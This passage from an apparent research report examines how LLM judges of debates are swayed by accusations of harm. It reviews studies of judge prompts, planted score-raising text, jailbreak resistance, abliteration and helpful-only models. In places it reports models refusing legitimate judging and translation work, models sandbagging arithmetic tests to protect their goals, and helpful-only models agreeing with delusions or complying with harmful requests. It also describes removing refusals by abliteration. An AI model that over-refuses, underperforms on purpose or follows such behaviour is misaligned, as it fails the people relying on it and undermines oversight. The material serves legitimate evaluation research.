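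Detailed instructions can also mislead an experimenter by changing the direction of a judge's errors without changing its accuracy much, as tests on newer models show. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, mark 600 answers against a reference. More detailed prompts rarely affected accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but they lowered the share of errors that were too lenient by 28.9 percentage points. A judge with average accuracy makes only about 21 errors in 600, so this shift amounts to roughly six errors. A rubric for debates could have a larger effect, turning a judge that errs towards the accuser into one that errs towards the accused, with no change in accuracy.

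Detailed prompts helped more on a subjective task. When the same models rated how toxic a sentence was, their average deviation from human ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The detailed prompts contained worked examples as well as rules, so we can't say which helped.

### Will the judge set aside its own view of harm?

Telling a safety-trained model to be neutral about harm means telling it to put aside something its developer trained into it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested something similar with 13 judges that labelled requests as safe or unsafe under a written definition. The researchers then altered the definition. Under one altered version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive subject was unsafe, even a question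 about where to find help. On requests in four languages, the judges changed 5% of their labels on average when they should have changed more than 15%.

Removing the definition hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the judges had already been relying on their own idea of safety. They were better at following definitions in other tests. When ball sports were the only unsafe subject, most judges labelled everything correctly. The exceptions included the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model, which mislabelled 15% to 45% of the requests that are unsafe by ordinary standards but have nothing to do with sport. When the researchers kept the altered definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges followed the definitions more than twice as closely.

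Judges may be poor at following an instruction to "disregard accusations of harm", particularly in debates about subjects such as self-harm, on which safety training gives them firm views. Wording the task without mentioning harm or safety may help. For example, the council could ask the judge which debater gave better evidence about the accounts and have it answer "1" or "2", though B's speech would still contain the word "dangerous".

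An experimenter can also check whether the difficulty is specific to harm. They could tell the judge to ignore every argument about money in a debate where money would normally count. If the judge follows that instruction but still responds to "dangerous", the problem isn't a general failure to follow instructions.

The evidence is mixed. Weng and colleagues' judges changed many of their verdicts on AI agents' actions when given a lenient policy instead of a strict one. Alloula and colleagues reply that this experiment tested only one policy change, on few judges. Models may also have weaker leanings of their own about agents' actions than about other subjects.

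Rigidity could also protect a judge from harm framing. In the same study, short explanations of recent slang made the judges more accurate, while irrelevant explanations had little effect. If a judge keeps to its own view of harm whatever its prompt says, it may also keep to that view when B calls something harmful without giving reasons. Harm framing should then work best where the judge has no settled view, as with a town's swimming pool, and a neutrality instruction should be most likely to help there too. These predictions are inferred from how judges label single requests and would need testing on debates.

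### Screening the debate first

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight defences against text planted in an answer to raise its score. Five changed the judge's prompt or how the judge received the answer. The other three tried to detect the planted text, either by measuring how improbable the wording was or by asking a language model to find it.

No single defence was the most robust, the most accurate on ordinary answers and the least demanding of compute. Breaking words into unusual fragments before the judge read them stopped the most attacks but made the judge substantially worse on honest answers. Asking a language model to screen each answer gave a better balance but required one extra call per answer.

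Screening looks like the most promising of the three detectors for harm framing as well, since "this is a dangerous position" is ordinary English and a detector that looks for improbable text wouldn't flag it. But the screening model has to distinguish harm framing from supported harm arguments, and it could easily remove some of the supported arguments too. If the judge would respond correctly to 80 of 100 supported harm arguments and the screen wrongly removes 15 of the 100 at random, the judge will respond correctly to only about 68.

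The screen could flag an accusation instead of removing it, but the judge would still see the word "dangerous", and the flag may count against B, which is unfair if the flag is a mistake. Removal works better in training, because B uses part of its word limit on a sentence the judge never reads and so has a reason to stop writing such sentences. If A has already answered "calling closure dangerous doesn't show that it is", the screen has to remove that too, or the judge can work out what B said.

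Li and colleagues also found that clear, well-structured prompt templates differed in how well they withstood attack. A neutrality line that works in one template may therefore fail in another, so experimenters should test it in several.

### When the judge has no good answer

Even a neutral-looking question can favour one side. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a text was toxic and then whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge says yes to one and no to the other. On average, GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 5.7% of items and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 66.3%. GPT-5 averaged 5.8%, but 10.7% when judging whether an answer gave usable help towards a prohibited goal. The Llama models leaned towards yes and OpenAI's towards no. The study did not measure how often judges changed their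 answers when asked the same question again, so some of these contradictions may be ordinary inconsistency.

In the pool debate, the experimenter could ask half the time whether the pool should close and half the time whether it should stay open. If the judge says yes to both, it hasn't reached a verdict, and if the prompt requires one, the winner will depend on how the question is worded.

Models also seem more likely to take sides when they judge than when they are asked directly. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models released in 2023 and 2024 on questions that people disagree about. Asked directly, the models often called the matter debatable. Their rate of neutral answers on controversial questions fell by 79 to 96 percentage points when they compared an argument for each side, with ties allowed, and by 35 to 75 points when they judged a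 debate.

This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the judges had to compare two pieces of writing on qualities such as relevance and depth, and one side can argue better on a question that nobody can settle. But a model that gives a balanced answer about the pool may still give an unbalanced verdict. If the council wants to know whether the arguments settle the matter, the prompt should include that question.

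The case for letting the judge declare no winner is strongest in close debates, where a slight influence can decide a forced choice. Suppose B's accusation wins it ten debates that were too close to call. If the judge had to choose and would otherwise have picked A, B gains ten wins. If the judge would otherwise have declared no winner, which counts as half a win, B gains only five. This reduces the incentive to accuse but doesn't remove it, because an accusation can still turn a tie into a win, as the appeal to consistency did. For a council, declaring no winner also has the advantage of returning the decision to people.

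The prompt has to offer neutrality as an answer, because Radharapu and colleagues found in early trials that GPT-4o rarely stayed neutral otherwise. Even with that option, how often a judge declared a tie depended mostly on which model was judging. Averaged over all the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever models were debating. At either rate, the option would be nearly useless without calibration, for example on debates where both sides argue equally well and others where one side is plainly right.

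Declaring a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes with the speaking order is also risky. When *Judging the Judges* tried this, GPT-4o's score on the adversarial pairs fell by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 7.5, because the rule threw away correct verdicts. Some disagreements also deserve a verdict, and Radharapu and colleagues accept that a lack of consensus isn't always a reason for a model to stay neutral.

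### How the instruction can do harm of its own

Telling the judge to "disregard any accusation that a position is harmful" brings up harm before the debate has started. In a debate about closing the pool where neither side has accused the other, the instruction may lead the judge to consider what harm closing it could do. Kapetanovic and colleagues' warning had this kind of side effect when it raised GPT-4.1's score by a quarter of a point on a text that came with nothing to disregard.

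Such a side effect can make a useless instruction look effective. Suppose B wins 40% of plain debates and 50% of accusing ones without the instruction, and 46% and 50% with it. The verdict shift falls from 10 points to 4, a 60% reduction, even though B wins just as many accusing debates as before. The shift shrinks only because the instruction makes the judge more worried about closure, which raises B's win rate in plain debates. Reporting all four win rates would reveal this, as would testing a control line of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the number of lanes.

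The instruction may also lead the judge to discount supported harm arguments, which would lower its harm sensitivity. The existing experiments couldn't have detected this. Every solution in Hwang and colleagues' scoring test contained an error, so a judge that became suspicious of any confident writer would have lost no accuracy. Every earlier label in Kapetanovic and colleagues' classification test was wrong, so ignoring it was always right. In the full set of 441 campaigns, the older classifier had been right about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing among three categories, so a judge that ignored all its labels would lose some useful information.

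A more careful instruction for the pool would be "A claim of harm counts only if the debater supports it and it bears on the question." This still lets the judge count the swimming figures, but it relies on the judge to make the distinction that harm framing is meant to blur, so more of the verdict shift may remain. Trying this instruction and the blanket order on the same debates would show how much each one reduces the judge's sensitivity to real harm. If judges' views are as fixed as Alloula and colleagues found, the two instructions may produce much the same verdicts, and the experimenter would do better to change the judge, perhaps by training one to follow rubrics.

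## Is a helpful-only model a fairer judge?

A helpful-only judge would probably refuse to judge debates less often, and one experiment suggests it would be less inclined to pick an answer just because it's harmless. But the experiment didn't involve accusations of harm, and the helpful-only models researchers have examined have faults that could make them worse judges in other ways.

If safety training makes a judge more likely to vote for debater B when B calls the pool's closure dangerous, a helpful-only judge, which lacks that training, should be harder to sway, and the council wouldn't need to tell it to set aside its views on harm. Pasch's finding that model judges penalise ethical refusals less than users do fits this argument, though it has other possible explanations. A helpful-only judge should also be willing to decide debates on subjects that a safety-trained model may refuse to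 discuss.

### When the judge won't judge

Refusal was a problem for some small judges in 2024. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) asked models whether an answer had fulfilled or refused an unsafe request, and compared their verdicts with human labels. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement with people and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column is for the base model, before any training as an assistant.

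| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Worked examples | Base model, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0 | −50.8 | 0.6 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 54.4 | 43.3 | −54.5 | 63.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 13.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.5 | 32.1 | 74.3 | 71.8 |

Xie and colleagues attribute Llama 3 8B's score of −50.8 to its safety training. The model reacted to the unsafe request it was reading about and declined to give a judgement. They counted this as disagreeing with the human label.

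With worked examples, three of the four base models did better than their assistant versions, but this is weak support for dropping safety training. The Mistral assistant fulfilled 67% of the unsafe requests in the same study, so excessive caution is unlikely to explain why worked examples hurt its performance so much. Small assistants may handle long prompts badly, which would fit with the largest model showing hardly any gap between its two versions.

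Some newer models still refuse legitimate work on unpleasant material. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked five models to translate or summarise 100 passages from Swiss criminal rulings, mostly about sexual offences. GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of the summaries and 7.0% of the translations, and Llama 3.3 70B refused about 7% of each. Gemma 4 31B almost never refused but added a content warning to 26.5% of its translations. Qwen3 32B neither refused nor added warnings, so a council that needs a judge that will answer may only have to pick a different safety-trained model.

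These reactions were also intermittent. Among requests that drew a refusal or a warning at least once in three attempts, only about a third did so every time. An experimenter who shows a judge each debate only once will therefore miss some of the debates it might refuse.

A short prompt may be enough to reduce the problem. Telling Llama that it was an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court halved its refusals in a sample of 500 requests. A longer prompt that explicitly permitted reproducing disturbing material mainly reduced warnings and had only a moderate effect on refusals. Wuhrmann and colleagues think a larger test is needed to confirm these effects. Translating a ruling is also easier to do neutrally than deciding who won an argument about it.

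### How developers make helpful-only models

One way to make a helpful-only model is to train a base model on requests and helpful answers, leaving refusals out of the data. Another is to train a safety-trained model to comply with harmful requests, which is called anti-refusal training. In a third method, abliteration, researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusing, then edit the model so that it can no longer produce that pattern.

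Only the first method produces a model that has never had safety training. The other methods remove something from a safety-trained model, and what they remove may not be the part that biases a judge.

In Wuhrmann and colleagues' experiments, abliteration cut Llama's refusals from 6.8% to zero but its warnings only from 7.9% to 5.1%. For a judge, the warnings seem more worrying than the refusals, because a model that comments on harm when asked for a translation may also give harm too much weight when asked about the council's accounts.

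Abliteration also lowered Llama's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 7.1 points and raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests in HarmBench from 14.5% to 55.5%. The higher compliance matters less for a judge that never talks to the public, but the lower TruthfulQA score might matter in the pool debate, where a claim like "if the pool closes, children will drown" can sound true even if nobody has checked it.

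There was one hint that removing refusals could make a judge more sensitive to real harm. A language model flagged 12.3% of the original Llama's summaries for omitting or softening explicit details, compared with 3.7% of the abliterated version's. The raters often disagreed about this label, so the numbers are rough. But a safety-trained judge that restates a debate before deciding it could leave out the very details that make a harm argument convincing.

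### Why developers use helpful-only models to rate answers

A model that supplies ratings for another model's training may apply rules other than the developer's. *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the developer's policy treats information about dangerous substances as harmless if it is probably available on the web. Given this policy, a safety-trained model still rates an answer about the chemicals in bombs as harmful, while a helpful-only model follows the policy.

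Ko and colleagues trace the use of helpful-only models as judges to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a helpful-only model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers against written principles and revised them. A later method, Rule Based Rewards, used a helpful-only model to grade answers directly. Neither project published how it made its model, so Ko and colleagues built their own.

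To make the helpful-only model, they used a classifier to remove refusals from a set of ChatGPT conversations and rated answers, then trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. They also added new refusals as examples of bad answers. A comparison model had the same kind of training on the unfiltered data and learned to refuse from it. On four sets of harmful or harmful-looking requests, the helpful-only model refused 15.1% and the comparison model refused 53.0%. The two had similar scores on most tests of general ability.

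The twins aren't perfectly matched, because the helpful-only model was trained on much less data as well as fewer refusals. The classifier marked 42% of the turns in the conversations as refusals, which is surprisingly high for everyday use of ChatGPT, so the filter probably removed many ordinary answers too.

Ko and colleagues tested the models as judges on 196 pairs of answers they had collected. Each pair had a safe answer and a harmful one that earlier annotators had judged better. The helpful-only model agreed with the annotators 69.9% of the time, its twin 30.1% and GPT-4o 19.4%.

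The twin and GPT-4o scored below the 50% that random choice would give, so they leaned towards the safe answer and weren't merely poor at recognising the better one. This resembles a judge deciding whether an earlier closure saved money based on which answer sounds less harmful. The 40-point gap between the twins is the best evidence here that a helpful-only judge might be fairer to debater A.

However, the harmful answer was correct in every pair, so a judge that always picked it would have scored 100%. The helpful-only model may have judged each pair on its merits, or it may simply favor harmful answers. Adding pairs where the safe answer is better would distinguish these possibilities. If the model still picked the harmful answer 70% of the time, its choices would not depend on the quality of the answers.

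The filter also removed refusals in which a model says that it doesn't know the answer. On a set of hard factual questions, the helpful-only model declined to answer 2.4% and its twin 20.0%. Each was right on fewer than 5% of the questions it attempted. The helpful-only model therefore gave wrong answers to 93% of all the questions and its twin to 76%, although Ko and colleagues conclude that factual reliability did not suffer. A judge with the same habit might name a winner in debates where it should say that neither side has made its case.

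### Faults in existing helpful-only models

Most helpful-only models don't come with a matched counterpart, and their makers rarely describe how they trained them. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, examined five helpful-only models: three versions of Claude (Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5), Jinx (made from Qwen3-32B) and an abliterated Qwen3.5. The researchers didn't use any of the five to judge debates, so the last column of the table is inference.

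| Fault | Where it appeared | What it might do to the pool judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, such as advising crimes or wishing for fewer restrictions | Often in Jinx, less in Sonnet 4 and the abliterated Qwen | Verdicts may reflect odd views of its own, including indifference to harm |
| Leftover refusals | Sonnet 4.5 and, less often, Opus 4.5 | Some debates get no verdict, and any lean towards the accuser may survive too |
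| Regret when asked about a harmful answer it has just given | Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 | If asked to check a verdict for A, it may switch to B |
| Agreement with users' delusions | All except Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers don't list | It may accept "this is a dangerous position" as a fact |
| Helping with harmful requests even when told to refuse them | Most of the five | It may ignore a rule that makes real harm count |

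Agreement with delusions is probably the most serious fault here. A judge that accepts whatever it reads would be easy to sway with an accusation, even if it were not especially sensitive to harm. It might accept A's denial just as readily, and then whoever spoke last would have the advantage.

The five models' failure to refuse when told to is a problem for Ko and colleagues' argument. They want a rater that can apply any safety policy, but their pairs only test whether it can be more permissive than usual. If the council's rule is to keep the pool open whenever closing it would leave fewer children able to swim, a judge that neglects strict rules would give the swimming figures too little weight. However, the models did obey other kinds of instruction, and refusing a request is a different task from judging under a rule.

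Helpful-only models may also respond less to other people's troubles. When users mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked an unrelated question, many of these models answered the question without acknowledging the loss, while safety-trained models nearly always expressed sympathy. This doesn't show that helpful-only models would overlook a supported harm argument. The researchers also found that, inside versions of Qwen3-30B they had trained, patterns associated with guilt and desperation were stronger in harmful answers than in harmless ones. These models presumably could still tell the two apart, but only a test of harm sensitivity can establish whether that affects their verdicts.

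The training itself seems to cause many of the faults. When the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, they saw misalignment, regret, excessive agreement and poor obedience to instructions to refuse. The models didn't become seriously misaligned when the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted, and that further training on harmless data written by people made this worse. So a developer who turns a helpful-only model into a judge shouldn't assume that training it on ordinary debates will remove its faults.

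Character training fixed some of these faults. The researchers wrote a description of how a well-behaved helpful-only model should act and added questions about it to the training. In some versions, they also trained the model on invented documents based on the description. These models gave fewer misaligned answers, rarely regretted complying and were better at refusing when told to. But they still often agreed with users' delusions, even though part of the training was meant to stop this. The versions trained on invented documents were also more likely to do worse on purpose in arithmetic tests when they had reason to think a high score would interfere with their goals.

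### Does helpfulness training undo safety training?

A safety-trained model may keep some effects of that training even after more ordinary training in being helpful, with no harmful examples, according to Plaut (2026) in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. A developer may therefore be unable to avoid these faults by training a model this way.

Plaut studied agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Most of the tasks were legitimate but risky if done carelessly, such as increasing a patient's medication when the request doesn't give the new dose. Plaut trained four small open models to act safely, then trained them to be helpful, and measured how much of the safety gain was left:

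persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Suppose a model scores 1.5 out of 3 for safety after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone, and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Helpfulness training then leaves 0.84 of the 1.0-point safety advantage, so persistence is 84%. Plaut found an average persistence of 84% at both training settings tried. When helpfulness training came first, safety training removed nearly all of the gain in helpfulness.

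If judging works the same way, helpfulness training would leave most of a judge's lean towards the accuser in place, but judging may differ. Plaut notes that other researchers have easily weakened refusals in ordinary chat, sometimes with harmless data. In Plaut's tasks, safety often meant asking a question before acting, which is compatible with being helpful, so helpfulness training was less likely to remove it. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, and the experiments cover only one benchmark, one training method and four small models.

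Starting from a base model avoids the question of which safety habits survive, but it doesn't guarantee a judge without them. In the study of helpful-only models, several base models were trained only on harmless mathematics examples. Some then followed instructions on other subjects but often refused harmful requests. They had presumably learned to refuse from their pretraining text, which now contains many examples of AI assistants refusing requests.

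### The experiment that would settle it

To find out whether safety training causes the bias, an experimenter needs two judges that differ only in safety training. Both should start from the same base model and learn from the same helpful answers, with refusals removed. The safety-trained judge then gets extra examples of refusing and avoiding harm. The helpful-only judge gets the same number of extra examples on neutral subjects, so that neither judge has had more training.

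Before introducing accusations, the experimenter should check that the two judges refuse harmful requests at clearly different rates, because the helpful-only judge may have inherited refusals from its base model. The two judges should also be about equally accurate on debates with known answers. Otherwise the weaker judge may look more biased only because it is more easily confused.

Both judges then read the same paired debates, in which each side makes the accusation "dangerous" and the control accusation "careless". They also read debates in which the losing side receives a supported harm argument. The table gives some possible results, all invented. It lists the shift towards the accuser in percentage points, first for "dangerous" and then for "careless".

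| Safety-trained judge's shifts | Helpful-only judge's shifts | Harm sensitivity, safety-trained / helpful-only | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 / +3 | +3 / +3 | 80% / 80% | Safety training causes the extra effect of "dangerous", and the helpful-only judge is fairer |
| +10 / +3 | +3 / +3 | 80% / 50% | The helpful-only judge resists accusations but also neglects real harm |
| +10 / +3 | +10 / +3 | 80% / 80% | Talk of harm sways both, so dropping safety training doesn't help |
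| +10 / +10 | +10 / +10 | 80% / 80% | Any hostile remark sways both, and harm has no special effect |
| +10 / +10 | +3 / +3 | 80% / 80% | Safety training makes the judge give way to hostility in general |
| +3 / +3 | +10 / +10 | 80% / 80% | The helpful-only judge is easier to push around |
| −5 / −5 | 0 / 0 | 80% / 80% | The safety-trained judge penalises abuse and the helpful-only judge ignores it |

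In the last case, the helpful-only judge is fairer to the accuser, who loses votes with the safety-trained judge over a sentence that has no bearing on the pool. But the safety-trained judge might be better for training debaters, because it gives them a reason to stop making accusations.

The first two rows differ only in harm sensitivity, so measuring it also requires enough debates. If one judge responds to 80% of supported harm arguments and the other to 70%, measuring the 10-point gap to within 5 points either way takes about 570 debates with such arguments. Using the same debates for both judges may reduce that number somewhat.

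One pair of judges isn't enough, however many debates they read. Training the same model twice on the same data can give slightly different results, so a gap between two judges may be an accident of one training run. Suppose an experimenter trains five pairs and finds that safety training adds 2, 9, 4, 7 and 3 points to the extra effect of "dangerous". Training only the second pair would have given an estimate of 9 points, but the average across all five is 5, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 8.6.

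Ko and colleagues' twins are close to what this experiment needs, except that they were trained on different amounts of data. They also have only 8 billion parameters, and judges that small may follow a debate too poorly for the result to apply to more capable judges. Large developers could run the experiment with stronger models, since some already keep helpful-only versions for internal testing.

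A third judge, made by abliterating the safety-trained one, would be worth adding. If it behaves like the helpful-only judge, researchers without the means to train a model from its base version can use abliteration instead. If it still favours whichever debater says "dangerous", then refusing and siding with the accuser are separate behaviours, and we won't learn much from tests on abliterated models about how safety training affects a judge.

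If the second row of the table were correct, the choice of judge would depend on the council's question. The helpful-only judge would be better for deciding whether the earlier closure saved money, since harm is irrelevant to that question. For deciding whether the pool should close, the council might prefer a judge that sometimes gives too much weight to the word "dangerous" over one that misses half of the real harms.

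## Can a separate judge be trained on paired examples?

A developer can train a judge on pairs of debates that differ only in an accusation. Similar training has made models less likely to adopt opinions that users state without reasons. But none of the studies below trained on accusations of harm, and a judge trained carelessly on such pairs could learn to ignore harm altogether.

### How pairs enter the training

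A separate judge starts as an ordinary language model, often a small one, which a developer then trains only on judging. Each example contains a question, the texts to compare and the right verdict. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training methods. Another model, the teacher, writes explanations that end in a verdict, and the developer sorts them by whether the verdict is right. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learns to reproduce the explanations with right verdicts. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer them to explanations with wrong verdicts.

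The simplest way to use pairs is to give both versions of a debate the same label. If the council's accounts show that the earlier closure saved money, debater A should win whether or not B calls A's position dangerous. Alternatively, the developer can penalise the judge whenever its two verdicts differ. If the judge gives A a probability of *p* in the plain version and *q* in the accusing version, then:

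loss = judging error + λ × (*q* − *p*)²

The judging error is −ln(probability given to the correct side), averaged over the two versions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for disagreement between them. Suppose A should win, *p* is 0.70 and *q* is 0.50. The judging error is (0.357 + 0.693)/2 = 0.525. If λ is 5, the penalty is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20 and the loss is 0.725. If training raises *q* to 0.70, the judging error falls to 0.357 and the penalty disappears.

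The penalty doesn't require a correct answer, so the developer can also use it on the question of whether the pool should close. The judging error is then left out, and only the 0.20 remains. But the penalty also disappears if *p* falls to 0.50, and then B's accusation would have changed the judge's view of a debate in which B never made it. A judge that gave A 50% in every debate would receive no penalty.

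To avoid this, the developer can record the original judge's verdict on each plain debate and train the new judge to give that verdict on both versions. A judge that gives every debate the same verdict will then be penalised wherever the original judge gave a different one. But the new judge could still do well by ignoring every sentence about harm, and it would then miss the swimming figures too.

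### Training models to resist a user's opinion

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant addition to its prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes. They had each model answer a multiple-choice question, then trained it to give the same answer when the user stated a preference for a particular wrong option. Such a remark resembles a bare label, but it comes from the user instead of a debater.

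| Model | Avoids the user's wrong answer, before → after | General knowledge score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

The four Gemma models improved by 10 to 13 percentage points with no loss of general knowledge. Gemini improved by only 3 points, but it had less room to improve. Training the models to have similar internal activity on the two prompts, instead of similar answers, worked about as well on the Gemma models but improved Gemini by less than a point.

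The same method had a larger side effect when Irpan and colleagues used it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one test, the share of attacks that succeeded against Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered a smaller share of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 98.1% to 73.1% on one set and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this drop to how they chose the training settings, and expect that adding examples of harmless requests would help.

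The choice of examples may also have contributed. The examples were all cases where the model had refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, so the correct response was always a refusal. A developer could make the same mistake with debates by keeping only pairs in which B wrongly won because of the word "dangerous". The accuser would then lose in every training example, and the judge might learn to vote against accusers. The developer could prevent this by also including pairs in which the accusation didn't affect the verdict, and pairs in which the accuser rightly wins both versions.

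### Right and wrong suggestions lose influence together

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four forms of consistency training on two small models, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They then took questions the models got wrong without a hint and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both by about the same amount, with the difference ranging from −2 to +7 percentage points.

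Gupta and colleagues count this as a failure because they want a model to keep following correct hints. For a judge of debates, it looks more like success, since a hint without reasons is no better as evidence than a bare label. It would be more worrying if hints backed by good reasons also lost their influence. The experiment didn't test that, but Gupta and colleagues cite earlier research in which training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion.

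The results for hints in new positions are more troubling. All the training hints came before the question. When a hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence, and another made one model slightly worse than before. Varying the position during training helped with hints at the end of the prompt, but on one model it halved the benefit for hints at the beginning. A developer should therefore put B's accusation in different rounds and different parts of a speech, and check each position separately, because otherwise B may be able to get around the training just by moving the accusation to the end of its speech.

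Another approach is to train a model on suggestions that don't predict the right answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained models on two-option questions with claims such as "90% of people choose X", which were right half the time. They rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for resisting a false claim and penalties for following a false claim or rejecting a true one. This method needs questions with known answers, so it would suit the question about the accounts but not the one about closing the pool.

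Wang and colleagues report that the accuracy of Qwen3-4B under misleading claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. But their results on 246 validation questions suggest that some of this gain came from better general reasoning. On these questions, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 80.8% with no claim, from 71.3% to 78.3% with a true claim and from 63.3% to 68.7% with a false one. The gap between true and false claims went from 8.0 to 9.6 points, so the claims seem to have influenced the model about as much as before.

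The bonus can also teach a judge to oppose the claim. Suppose the bonus and both penalties are worth 0.5 and a correct answer is worth 1. A judge that cannot tell whether the claim is true scores 0.25 on average by following it (half of 1 minus half of 0.5) and 0.50 by opposing it (half of 1.5 minus half of 0.5). The two choices would score the same if the penalty for rejecting a true claim were twice the bonus. With a similar bonus for resisting accusations, an undecided judge would learn to side with the accused.

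### Pairs in which the verdict should change

To keep a judge sensitive to real harm, the developer needs to include supported harm arguments that should change its verdict. A training set for the pool might contain these examples, all with the same plain debate as their starting point:

| Added to the debate | Question | Verdict to train |
|---|---|---|
| B calls A's position dangerous | Either | Same as in the plain version |
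| A calls B's position dangerous | Either | Same as in the plain version |
| B cites the fall in swimming ability | Did the earlier closure save money? | Same as in the plain version |
| B cites the fall in swimming ability | Should the pool close, given that the council will keep it open if fewer children would learn to swim? | B wins |

In the last row, the council's resolution determines the label if the figures are true and A cannot rebut them. Without such a standard, the developer can again keep only the debates where several people agree that the harm is decisive, but the judge will then learn those people's values. The developer can still use debates on which they disagree to train the judge to ignore the word "dangerous".

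Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, where they trained a model to write about left-wing and right-wing subjects in the same way. They note that rewarding balance alone pushes the model towards hedging and refusing on both sides. They therefore multiplied each answer's balance score by its helpfulness score, so an evasive answer scored low however balanced it was. Together with separate training on helpfulness, this raised Qwen3-14B's consistency in tone from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. A developer could likewise multiply the share of debates in which the judge ignores harm framing by the judge's harm sensitivity. A judge that never changed its verdict would then score 100% × 0% = 0.

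Writing enough of these pairs by hand would be slow. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) automated the work for judges that assess one answer at a time. For each labelled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if DeepSeek-R1 reached the intended verdict both times. They used the original answers and the pairs to train Qwen3-8B as a separate judge for each of six criteria, including criminal content, harmful content and factual correctness.

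| Training | Average score across the six criteria (macro-F1) |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Single answers and pairs | 90.4 |

The best judge also beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 78.6, but Gemini had no training on these criteria, while the small judge was trained on examples labelled in the same way as the test. The 2.5-point gain from adding pairs is a fairer measure, though some of it may come from the larger training set, since the judges trained on both kinds of example had nearly twice as many examples. On correctness, where the gain was about 3 points, the same question could appear in training and in the test with different answers. Adding a wrong answer to a question in training could therefore have prepared the judge for a similar wrong answer in the test.

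Zangooei and colleagues didn't test the effect of framing. The two answers in every pair have opposite labels, so the judge never trains on a pair where only the wording changes and the verdict should stay the same. They intended the answers to differ only in whether they met the criterion, but in one of their examples the answers differ in other ways too. The question is how to pickpocket a stranger. One answer gives advice, and the other begins "I cannot and will not" and offers to discuss personal safety instead. A judge could get this pair right by looking for a polite refusal, and a judge that learned this shortcut would be easier to fool with an apology like the ones Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added to unsafe answers.

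The swimming figures allow a cleaner pair. In one version, the share of children able to swim "fell from 70% to 45%", and in the other it "rose from 45% to 70%". Both have the same length, tone and subject, but only the first is a reason to keep the pool open. If the training set contains only the first, the judge may learn to treat any sentence with percentages as a supported argument about harm, and B will learn to add percentages.

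### Learning the rubric or the wording

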